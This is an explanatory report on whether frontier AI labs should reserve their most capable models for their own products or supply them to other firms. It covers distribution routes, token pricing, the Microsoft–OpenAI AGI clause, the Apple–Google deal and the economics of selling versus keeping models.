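# Should frontier AI labs keep general intelligence to their own products or supply it to other firms?

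## How a general-purpose model reaches the people who use it

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is a single AI model that people can use for many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, finding a fault in a program or answering customers' complaints. The few companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier labs. A lab can use its model in its own products, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, and it can supply the model to other firms, which build their own products on it. The large labs currently do both. The dispute over whether they should is about competition, safety and who gains from the technology, and much of it depends on how a model gets from the lab to its users.

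ChatGPT consists of an application, which the user sees, and a model, which produces the answers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) treats these as separate layers. There are two more layers below the model, cloud data centres and chips. A company that owns both a model and an application running on it is vertically integrated. A firm that builds its application on another company's model is a downstream firm.

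### One training run, many products

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

The model need not change from one customer to the next, because companies can do most of the tailoring through the text they send it. A legal software company puts its own instructions and a client's documents ahead of the user's question, and a hospital's supplier puts in different ones. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, found that writing instructions was still the main way companies adapted a model. Retrieval, which means looking up relevant documents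 and adding them to the request, came second. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a firm's own examples, remained a niche practice.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, distinguish a large fixed cost of training, an extra cost for each fine-tuned version, and a low cost for each use. If training costs F and each request costs c to serve, the average cost over n requests is F/n + c. For example, if training costs $1 billion and each request costs one cent to serve, the average is $1.01 at a billion requests and two cents at a hundred billion. A lab therefore has a reason to want more requests, whether they come through its own products or other firms'.

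That account dates from the time of simple chatbots, and the cost of use matters more now. An agent, which works through a task by itself over many steps, may call the model dozens of times for one job. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. That figure covers both training and serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate a cost per request. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that $5.0 billion of the quarter's costs went on computing under short-term commitments. Such capacity costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, so serving one more customer is cheap only while a lab has computing to spare.

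General intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most of the mental work that people do, though definitions differ. OpenAI's charter ties the term to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale that grades systems on how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A system could meet one standard but not the other. Whichever definition is used, labs already face the question of whether to supply other firms, because models on sale today are general enough to be used in thousands of unrelated products. The question matters more as models become more general. Vipra and Korinek suggest that, in the limit, the makers of such models may compete for the entire economy.

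### The routes, from most to least confined

A lab can use several of these routes at once, even for the same model. The table gives the usual arrangement for each route, but contracts vary, most of all in the fifth and sixth rows.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who sets the price | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The lab | The lab | No sale takes place | The lab |
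| The lab's own products | The lab | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Selected partners | The lab | The partner and the lab | The lab, often by negotiation | The lab |
| API open to most customers | The lab | The downstream firm and the lab | The lab for the model, the firm for its product | The lab, or the firm for its own users |
| Resale through a cloud company | The lab, and the cloud company where it hosts a copy | The downstream firm and the host; the lab if the contract allows | The lab and the cloud company, by contract | Either, within the contract |
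| Another firm's brand | The lab, or the brand's owner if it may run a copy | The brand's owner, and the lab if the lab runs the model | The brand's owner | The brand's owner, or the lab within the contract |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, for that copy only |

Internal use is anything a lab does with a model inside the company, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Sacra cites a press report from November 2026 that Anthropic's 15-person chip team was using Claude for engineering and design. A model used only internally brings in no sales, but it can still do valuable work for its owner.

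A lab reaches the public directly through its own products. Sacra reports that by August 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users. Google can also build Gemini into Search, Android and its office software, where people encounter the model without seeking it out.

A lab can supply a model to selected partners only, limiting access to named organisations or approved uses. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 this way, through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its Project Glasswing gave chosen organisations an earlier Mythos model to secure their software.

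An API, or application programming interface, lets another firm's software send requests to a lab's model. The firm pays by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists July 2026 prices ranging from $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that more than 9,000 organisations had each put over 10 billion tokens through its API, and nearly 200 had passed a trillion.

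Cloud companies resell models to customers who already buy computing from them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Amazon and Google also each own a stake in Anthropic and supply its computing. Google sells its own model, Gemini, on the same platform as Claude.

Embedding a model under another firm's brand overlaps with the API route, since most downstream products carry their own maker's name. The clearest cases of embedding are large, individually negotiated deals, such as Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models and Apple's use of Google's. The consulting firm PwC packages Claude into work for its clients. End users may never learn whose model gave the answer.

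With open weights, the lab publishes the file containing the model's weights and cannot recall copies that others have already made. Fireworks, an American hosting company, runs Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keeps no customer data, so requests need not reach Moonshot, the lab that developed Kimi. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi. Some open models are more open than others. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Meta's Llama models come with licence terms that Meta could in theory use to discriminate among customers.

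### One request, there and back

A lawyer might upload a contract to a small software firm's contract-review product and ask which clauses depart from the client's standard terms. The firm's software adds instructions that the lawyer never sees, fetches the standard terms from a database, and picks a model suited to the job. It then sends all of this to the lab's API with a key that identifies the firm's account. Some firms send requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to other companies' models. A gateway makes it easy to change supplier, but it also means one more company handles the text.

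The lab's software checks the key and the account's limits. Safeguards (the filters, monitoring and account checks that limit misuse) may block the request at this point or withhold the answer later. The model produces its reply token by token while a meter counts the tokens. The reply goes back to the firm, whose software may check it, send a follow-up request or reformat the result before the lawyer sees anything.

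Sacra gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A call with 20,000 input tokens and a 2,000-token reply therefore costs 12 cents, with eight cents for the input and four for the output. If the product works as an agent and makes fifty such calls, the job costs $6. If the lawyer pays a flat monthly fee, the firm selling the product bears the risk of heavy use.

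The lab typically knows the firm that holds the account better than it knows the lawyer, but it can still act on users further down the chain. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked the rival lab xAI, which had been reaching Claude through Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan describe this as a supplier blocking a customer of its customer. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), xAI had been using Cursor to help train and test its own model.

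### Getting a model, and getting the same one

Arguments about access often conflate whether other firms get a lab's model at all with whether they get the same model that the lab's own products use. A lab could sell to every firm that asks but keep its newest model for itself, or sell to only five firms and give them exactly what its own engineers have.

It is harder to tell whether customers receive the same product than whether they have access to one, because the model's weights are only part of what they receive. According to Sacra, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. A security company with access only to Fable uses the same weights as one with access to Mythos, but may not be able to do the same work. Release dates, speed, usage limits and the tools around a model can also differ between customers.

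Two products that use the same model weights can also face quite different costs. Anthropic sells individuals a plan for $100 or $200 a month, with a large usage allowance that they can draw on in Claude Code. A rival coding product that buys Claude through the API pays by the token.

Some outside firms have received equal treatment too. Tully and colleagues credit part of Cursor's early success to offering Claude Sonnet 3.5 the moment it launched, when Anthropic had no coding agent of its own on sale. Customers mostly have to rely on the lab to tell them which model produced an answer. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving cryptographically that an output came from a particular model without revealing the weights, but the company has no plans to deploy it.

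### Who supplies the models

Three labs receive most of what companies spend on model APIs. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic received 40% of this spending in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open-weight models accounted for 11% of business use, down from 19% a year earlier.

The same report is the source of a much-repeated figure of $37 billion, which is its total for business spending on generative AI in 2025. The total consists of $19 billion for applications and $18 billion for what the report calls infrastructure, including $12.5 billion for model APIs. It leaves out chips, the serving of models by cloud companies, and AI features inside existing software. Ramzanali and Rajan, however, give the $37 billion as what enterprises spend on access to model APIs, and Brookings applies the three labs' combined share of almost 90% to the whole sum. Other counts include different kinds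 of spending, and *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found a fortyfold range among four widely cited figures published in 2025.

Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its market-share estimates deserve some caution. They come from a survey of 495 American decision-makers, weighted by the size of each company's applications and checked against public financial reports. Menlo's figures give Anthropic 40% of $12.5 billion, or $5.0 billion, but Anthropic's entire worldwide revenue for 2025, including subscriptions, was $4.6 billion. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the survey ran in November and Anthropic's share had been climbing all year. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), a Menlo press release in National Law Review, put that share at 32% in the middle of the year.

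A rival survey reverses the order. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 very large companies and found that about 56% of model spending went to OpenAI. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in OpenAI. Unlike the other survey, theirs left out AI coding start-ups, which matters because Anthropic sells best in coding. In both surveys, a few suppliers hold most of the market, but 81% of the large companies were using or testing three or more families of models.

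The market is now larger than these figures suggest. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although growth had slowed from the previous quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Sacra reports that customers paid Anthropic $26.3 billion for metered use in the first nine months of the year, which was 79% of the company's revenue and more than twice Menlo's estimate for every lab's API sales in 2025. Some of that came from businesses that pay by usage for Anthropic's own applications, not from downstream firms. The labs' totals are also hard to compare. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) points out that Anthropic reports revenue before subtracting resellers' share, which makes its sales look larger relative to those of companies that subtract it.

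More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

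## Licences that decide which firms may offer a model

A customer can buy a lab's model through a cloud company, or use it inside another firm's product, only if the lab has agreed. The agreement is usually a licence, a contract that lets a partner use or resell the technology within set limits. An exclusive licence also stops the lab from giving the same rights to anyone else. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI was exclusive for years and became non-exclusive in April 2026, so it is an example of both arrangements. Under its agreement with Google, Apple puts its own name on models based on Google's technology.

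### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019

In July 2019 OpenAI was a research organisation that needed money for computing. Its leaders considered building a product but decided that this would mean changing their focus. They chose instead to license some of their "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The prefix "pre" meant that Microsoft was paying for technology up to AGI and had no claim on AGI itself. This limit fitted OpenAI's stated mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive wordings of the deal.

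Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 onwards, according to Fortune (2025). It became the only company that could offer OpenAI's models through its own cloud, Azure. Downstream firms could still buy from OpenAI directly, but one that did all its computing with Amazon could not add OpenAI's models to its Amazon account.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, so its announcement could end Microsoft's rights. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In December 2024 the news site The Information described a more concrete test, from an undisclosed agreement the companies had made in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until the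 technology could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

### What Microsoft would have lost

Under the terms in force before October 2025, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved, according to Willison. The companies never published the whole contract, and it is unclear whether Microsoft would also have lost the rights to older models it was already selling. The 2019 wording suggests that it might have kept those rights.

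In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with more exact terms. It required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The table compares the effects a verified declaration would have had under that agreement with the terms that replaced it six months later.

| What Microsoft held | October 2025 terms, once the panel verified AGI | Terms since April 2026 |
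|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Continues through 2032, including AGI models | Continues through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Ends | Already gone |
| Azure as the only cloud for OpenAI's API | Ends | Already gone, though new products reach Azure first |
| Rights to confidential research methods, and to models meant only for research or internal use | End, if they have not already expired in 2030 | Absent from the announcement |
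| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends | Runs through 2030, up to a cap |
| Stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI | No link to AGI | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |

By this stage the clause no longer kept AGI from Microsoft if OpenAI put it on sale. Microsoft could have gone on using it through 2032, though other clouds could have sold it too. But if OpenAI kept a model for its own use, Microsoft had rights to it only as part of the research methods, and it would have lost those rights as soon as the panel agreed that AGI had arrived.

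Both companies also gained some freedom in October 2025. OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met capability criteria, and could supply American national security agencies through any cloud. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that the earlier deal had restrained a possible competitor to OpenAI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before a declaration of AGI, it would face computing limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

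### Why the clause was hard to apply

The standard in OpenAI's charter is a reasonable description of an ambition, but it is hard to use in a contract clause that would end rights worth billions of dollars on a single day. The charter does not list the economically valuable work that counts or specify how far a system must outperform humans at it. AI systems also improve unevenly, passing skilled people at some paid tasks while still failing at others.

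The profit test set a threshold for profit rather than for general intelligence. A lab might earn $100 billion by selling advertisements in a chatbot that fell well short of AGI. It might also build AGI, use it only for research and earn very little from it. The reported wording referred to the ability to generate profits, so the two companies could have argued over a forecast before there were any accounts to examine.

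The two companies also had conflicting interests, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Moving the final decision from OpenAI to an expert panel addressed this conflict but not the definition. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed, and outsiders still knew it only from press reports.

Even with a perfect test for AGI, the clause would have done only part of what people hoped, because it didn't oblige OpenAI to share AGI with other firms. Once Microsoft's licence ended, OpenAI could have sold AGI to everyone, sold it only to a few chosen customers or kept it to itself.

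### The end of exclusivity

Amazon put pressure on the arrangement in February 2026, when it invested $15 billion in OpenAI and announced plans to invest another $35 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. They still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what a product needs and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, which The Next Web puts at 20%, up to an undisclosed total.

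These payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any force. The Next Web agrees, saying the clause was by then a governance liability and no longer a practical safeguard. Their reading is hard to dispute, because exclusivity has ended and the payments are fixed by date, which leaves little for a declaration of AGI to end.

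Amazon began offering OpenAI's models in a limited preview the next day. By June they were on general sale through Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells access to many companies' models.

### Gemini technology under Apple's name

Apple's arrangement with Google concerns a finished consumer product. In a joint statement published by Google (2026) in January, the companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which the next Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Siri and Apple's other AI features, would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple (2026) presented the results in June under the names users see, Siri AI and Apple Intelligence, and described the models as custom-built in collaboration with Google. Pictures that users generate carry SynthID, Google's hidden watermark.

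It is unclear whether the model that answers Siri users should be called Gemini. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers" (Welch, 2026, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*). MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* describes the cloud models as Apple's own, trained on proprietary data and then refined with data from Google's frontier models. This is consistent with the January statement if Google supplied technology that Apple used to make separate models. Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, said that the most powerful of these, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is similar in quality to Google's frontier models.

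Apple says that two of the five models run on the user's device and two more, including the image generator, run on servers with Apple's own chips. The fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles the hardest jobs, such as tasks with many steps, and runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Apple still controls the software there. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple devices trust only software that the company has cryptographically approved, wherever that software runs.

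Some users' requests therefore go to Google's data centres. Apple promises that the system doesn't store personal data or let anyone, including Apple, access it, and that Apple doesn't train its models on users' private data or interactions. If the design works as Apple describes, Google learns less from a Siri request than a lab usually learns from a request to its API. Apple committed to publishing the software so that outside researchers could check its promises. When it announced the system, it also warned that the version on Google's cloud would reach its full protections only gradually, over a summer preview.

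Neither Apple nor Google has disclosed the price of their deal. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri AI* (2025) cites unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, who described a payment of about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Financial Times report that the companies structured the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence. With about 1.5 billion iPhone users (Fortune, 2026), the reported price is roughly 67 cents per user per year. The cost per person able to use the AI features is higher because older iPhones can't run them.

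A billion dollars is also small compared with what Google pays Apple. MacRumors' *Here's How Much Apple is Paying Google to Power the New Siri* (2025) reports that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 for its search engine's place on Apple devices.

Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, argues that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Apple controls the software, and the machines that run four of the five models, which gives it some protection from day to day. It has less protection when it wants a better generation of models and needs Google's help again. Google's leverage also depends on what Apple may keep if the agreement ends, which the companies haven't made public.

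### What exclusivity does for each side

An exclusive licence narrows the lab's reach. While Microsoft's lasted, customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds could not get OpenAI's models through the provider they already used. Amazon now sells the models on Bedrock, and InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the prices match OpenAI's own. Usage counts towards sums that customers have already committed to spend with Amazon, so a company with such a commitment may find it far easier to buy there than to open a new account. OpenAI (2026) announced on 1 December that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. It gave no figures, and fast growth is easier when starting from zero.

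A lab that supplies its model through another company's product depends on that company's decisions about where and when to launch. Apple is initially withholding Siri AI from iPhones in the European Union, and from China while it works through regulatory requirements there. Google can sell Gemini to other customers in the meantime, but it can't make Apple launch sooner.

Exclusivity makes an uncertain investment easier for a partner to justify. OpenAI had little to sell in 2019, but Microsoft could expect any success to bring customers to Azure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) credits the arrangement with boosting Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom. Investors in 2026 no longer insisted on exclusivity. Amazon put its first $15 billion into OpenAI while Microsoft still held exclusive rights, and both Amazon and Google hold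 stakes in Anthropic without exclusive rights to Claude.

Shares and computing contracts can give a partner much of what exclusivity gave it. In the quarter to September 2026, after exclusivity had ended, Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its revenue (24matins, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026). But all these examples involve labs that already had large sales. A young lab with no product might still have to offer exclusive rights to raise comparable sums.

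Exclusivity can leave the partner dependent too. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) takes its estimate from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. Microsoft has begun to reduce this dependence with its own models, which it introduced in June, about six weeks after giving up its exclusive licence (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). A partner that loses exclusive rights has more reason to build a substitute, which may give customers another supplier.

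Rival clouds gain the most from non-exclusive terms, since an exclusive licence stops them from selling the model. Rival product makers gain less, because a lab free to supply everyone can still refuse particular firms. Brookings recounts that Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf in 2025 when OpenAI was about to buy it. A right to offer models first, such as Azure's, can also preserve part of the advantage that an exclusive licence gave. Microsoft's announcement sets no minimum length for Azure's lead, and a head start of a few hours would matter much less than one of several months.

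### Which clouds sell which models

By late 2026 the three big cloud companies were all selling models from labs that compete with them or with their partners. The table lists that year's launches, and some of these services may have added newer versions since.

| Cloud | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | GPT-6 Astra, 8 September | Claude Fable 5.1, September | No launch identified |
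| Microsoft | New products, ahead of other clouds under the April contract | Claude Fable 5, June | No launch identified |
| Google | Allowed since April; no launch identified | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | Gemini 4 Neon, November |

Several of these dates come from AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In its December announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Amazon's customers can build with Astra but did not give a version number.

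Claude has the widest distribution of the three families. Google sells computing and owns shares in Anthropic, so it can gain even when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini. Anthropic has kept control over the terms of use despite this wide distribution. It classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", and AWS (2026) tells customers that extra rules on data retention, safety review and access apply to such models wherever they are offered.

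## When a lab earns more by keeping its model, and when users gain

A lab that sells access to its model earns a share of the value its customers create, in every industry that buys it. If it keeps the model for its own products, it can earn much more from each market, but only where it can build a good product and get people to pay for it, and a company that excels at training models may know very little about insurance claims or architects' drawings.

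### Selling to ten firms or building six products

Suppose ten firms in different markets would each gain $100 million a year from having the best model instead of the next best. If the lab collects 60% of that gain through its prices, it earns $600 million a year by selling to all ten. These numbers are made up and leave out the fixed cost of training.

If the lab keeps the model, it can build its own products in some of the ten markets. Each product earns $200 million a year, because no competitor has as good a model, and costs $50 million to build and run, which leaves $150 million. Two products would net $300 million, half of what selling the model earns. Four would match selling, and six would net $900 million. The lab therefore has to judge how many markets it can enter successfully, which depends on its sales staff, its knowledge of each industry and its customers' trust as well as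 on the model.

If other labs catch up a little, the best model might be worth only $40 million a year more to each firm than the next best, and each of the lab's own products might earn $80 million. Selling would then bring in $240 million. Six products would earn $480 million but still cost $300 million, leaving $180 million. A lab with six products, which did better by keeping its model when its lead was wide, would now do better by selling it, because revenue from either strategy has fallen by 60% while the cost of building products hasn't fallen. The lab would need eight products to match its earnings from selling.

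A lab could also build products in some markets, refuse to supply its competitors there, and sell its model to everyone else.

| What the lab does | Yearly earnings with a wide lead | Yearly earnings with a narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to all ten firms | $600m | $240m |
| Keeps the model and builds two products | $300m | $60m |
| Keeps the model and builds six products | $900m | $180m |
| Builds two products and sells to the other eight firms | $780m | $252m |
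| Builds six products and sells to the other four firms | $1,140m | $276m |

In either case, a lab earns the most by both using its model in its own products and supplying it to other firms. A lab that supplies its model to no one gives up fees in markets it doesn't plan to enter, so it would need another reason to withhold it. It might fear that a customer will train a copy on the model's answers, or that someone will misuse the model.

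A lab profits from supplying a competitor whenever the competitor's fees exceed the profit that the lab's own product loses to it. If a coding company would pay the lab $60 million and take $40 million of profit from the lab's own coding tool, the lab earns $20 million more by selling. A competitor that the lab turns away may also buy from another supplier. Park (2026), in *OpenAI’s Cursor Termination Turns Model Supply Into a Competitive Weapon*, reports that OpenAI stopped supplying Cursor two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding company. Within hours, according to The State of AI, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing for Claude inside Cursor.

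### The argument that a narrow lead favours keeping

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz came to a different conclusion in July 2026, in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. If one or two labs are far ahead, he argued, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several are roughly tied, a model isn't worth much on its own, and the labs should sell the best products they can build on it. He put OpenAI and Anthropic in between, with a real but fairly small lead. A lab in that position might do best to keep its strongest model and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older technology. It will soon have to compete on products anyway, and selling the model would strengthen its rivals.

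This conflicts with the example above because the example keeps the lab's share of each customer's gain at 60% as the lead narrows, while Kantrowitz expects competition to push that share down. If it fell to 30%, selling access would bring in $120 million under the narrow lead, less than the $180 million from six products. The two strategies would earn the same at 45%. So a narrow lead favours keeping the model only if competition cuts the price of access faster than it cuts the earnings of the lab's own products.

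That could well happen. A software firm can often change models with little work, while a company that has trained its staff on a product is slower to switch. But the other labs are building products too. In Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, published earlier the same month, Kantrowitz warned that Anthropic and OpenAI would have to compete with everyone on products as their margins on models shrank.

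The evidence on prices is mixed. Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released cheap, capable models within eight days in July 2026. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and was competitive with it on coding benchmarks. Yet Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported at the end of the month that business customers were still paying Anthropic premium prices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes the company's weaker third quarter to its models losing ground to OpenAI's. Its revenue still grew by about 45% in three months.

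A short lead also gives a lab little time to profit from keeping its model. If a new product takes nine months to build and competitors will catch up in six, the lab will have lost its lead before the product goes on sale. Keeping the model makes more sense for a lab that already has products, a sales force and customers who will stay after the lead disappears. Anthropic and OpenAI fit that description much better now than they did in 2024.

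Kantrowitz conceded that withholding the best models would probably wreck the labs' API revenue just as they were preparing to go public. He quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had rejected the idea that week: "I want to put that in everyone's hands." Altman added that concentrated power over AI was "a terrifying thing". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise says that a few institutions should not control most of AI's capability and most of the gains from it.

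In an earlier interview, a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building*, Altman said he had always opposed vertical integration but now thought he had been wrong. That view is compatible with his later statement, since a vertically integrated company can still sell its models to anyone. But neither statement commits OpenAI to offering any particular model to other firms, or to offering it as soon as its own products get it.

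Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in April that it was "only a matter of time" before the most powerful models were available only to their makers and everyone else got smaller versions. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, which quotes him, notes that he sits on Cursor's board and has invested in the company. Cursor buys models from the labs, so he knows the problem from the customer's side, but he also gains if the labs come under pressure to keep selling.

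On 17 August The Information reported that researchers at the labs and the developers who buy from them regarded continued access as an open question. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, 龙's Chinese summary of the report, gives three reasons why the labs might restrict their APIs: misuse, copying by competitors, and higher profits from applications. These reasons can reinforce each other. Anthropic deliberately weakened its Fable model for cybersecurity work, but a lab doesn't have to apply the same limits to a model that runs its own applications. A precaution against misuse can therefore give the lab's products an advantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

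The same report explains why a lab would hesitate to cut off its competitors. API sales are a core part of Anthropic's revenue, which was about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier. As the leading seller of API access, Anthropic would also risk a large antitrust investigation.

The labs have gone on selling since then, and new models from both reached Amazon's cloud in September. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models comes closest to what Kantrowitz described. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside a service that scans companies' code for weaknesses, while still declining to release the model for general use. Most customers could buy the model's results but couldn't build on the model itself. However, Anthropic does let selected organisations use Mythos more directly,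 and it says it limits access because the model can attack computer systems, so this case doesn't prove that keeping models is more profitable.

### The labs' products and the specialists' reply

Coding was the first large market in which a lab competed with its own customers. Programmers were already using Claude through Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot when Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. Brookings cites an estimate by the research firm CB Insights that by early 2026 the three products together had more than 70% of the market, split roughly equally. By June Claude Code had overtaken the other two in revenue, according to The Decoder.

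Anthropic next released tools for law and finance in February 2026, mostly as additions to its Cowork product, and the share prices of Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell information and software to those professions, fell sharply. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* cites The Information's count of 13 industry-specific Anthropic tools by June. The latest, all from May, were Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business and agents for financial services. Anthropic has also released a design tool that competes with Figma and Canva, and it has moved into drug discovery.

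OpenAI has done the same. *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) describes executives who were counting on business products for the company's future. OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, and a platform, Frontier, where companies can run agents that handle office work. Google sells coding tools and a suite of business applications built on Gemini.

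Part of the pressure comes from what the labs and cloud companies are spending. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year to give investors a 10% return on the data centres and equipment they are paying for. Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that if models become a low-margin commodity, the labs will need revenue from applications to justify that spending. This is a persuasive reason to build applications but a much weaker reason to stop selling models, since a company with bills that large can hardly afford to give up its existing income.

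The labs' customers reasonably reply that a specialist can get more out of a model than its maker can. A legal software company knows which clauses worry a bank's lawyers. It already has contracts with law firms and staff they can call when something goes wrong. A hospital buying software wants a supplier that understands medical records and will accept responsibility for mistakes. If these advantages account for most of a product's value, a lab that keeps its model and builds a mediocre legal product will earn less than if it had supplied the model to a company with a good one. Brookings expects most law and financial firms to keep wanting an outside company to check the software they rely on for important work.

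Even a frontier lab can find that another company has the better product. 虎嗅网's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), a Chinese account of how large technology companies restrict one another's tools, says that Google barred most of its employees from using Claude Code, a competitor's coding tool, over security concerns. Some teams at Google DeepMind kept using it, including people who work on Gemini, Google's own frontier model.

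Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, tried to reassure an audience of worried executives in the summer of 2026. "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor," he said, according to Semafor. Cursor's $60 billion sale supports him, since it came after more than a year of competition from Claude Code. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, said that the number of tokens on its platform had risen 14-fold in six months. That is weaker evidence, because a move from chatbots to agents would raise the token count without necessarily bringing in much more revenue. Both Cursor and Harvey have begun training their own models, so they evidently don't think the labs' assurances are enough.

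The specialists' advantage may also shrink. The labs now send engineers to help large customers install their models, and those engineers learn how banks, retailers and manufacturers operate. Semafor compares this to reconnaissance, but notes that the labs say they won't use what they learn to compete with their customers. It also asks whether a lab would earn more by helping Pfizer discover drugs or by discovering them itself.

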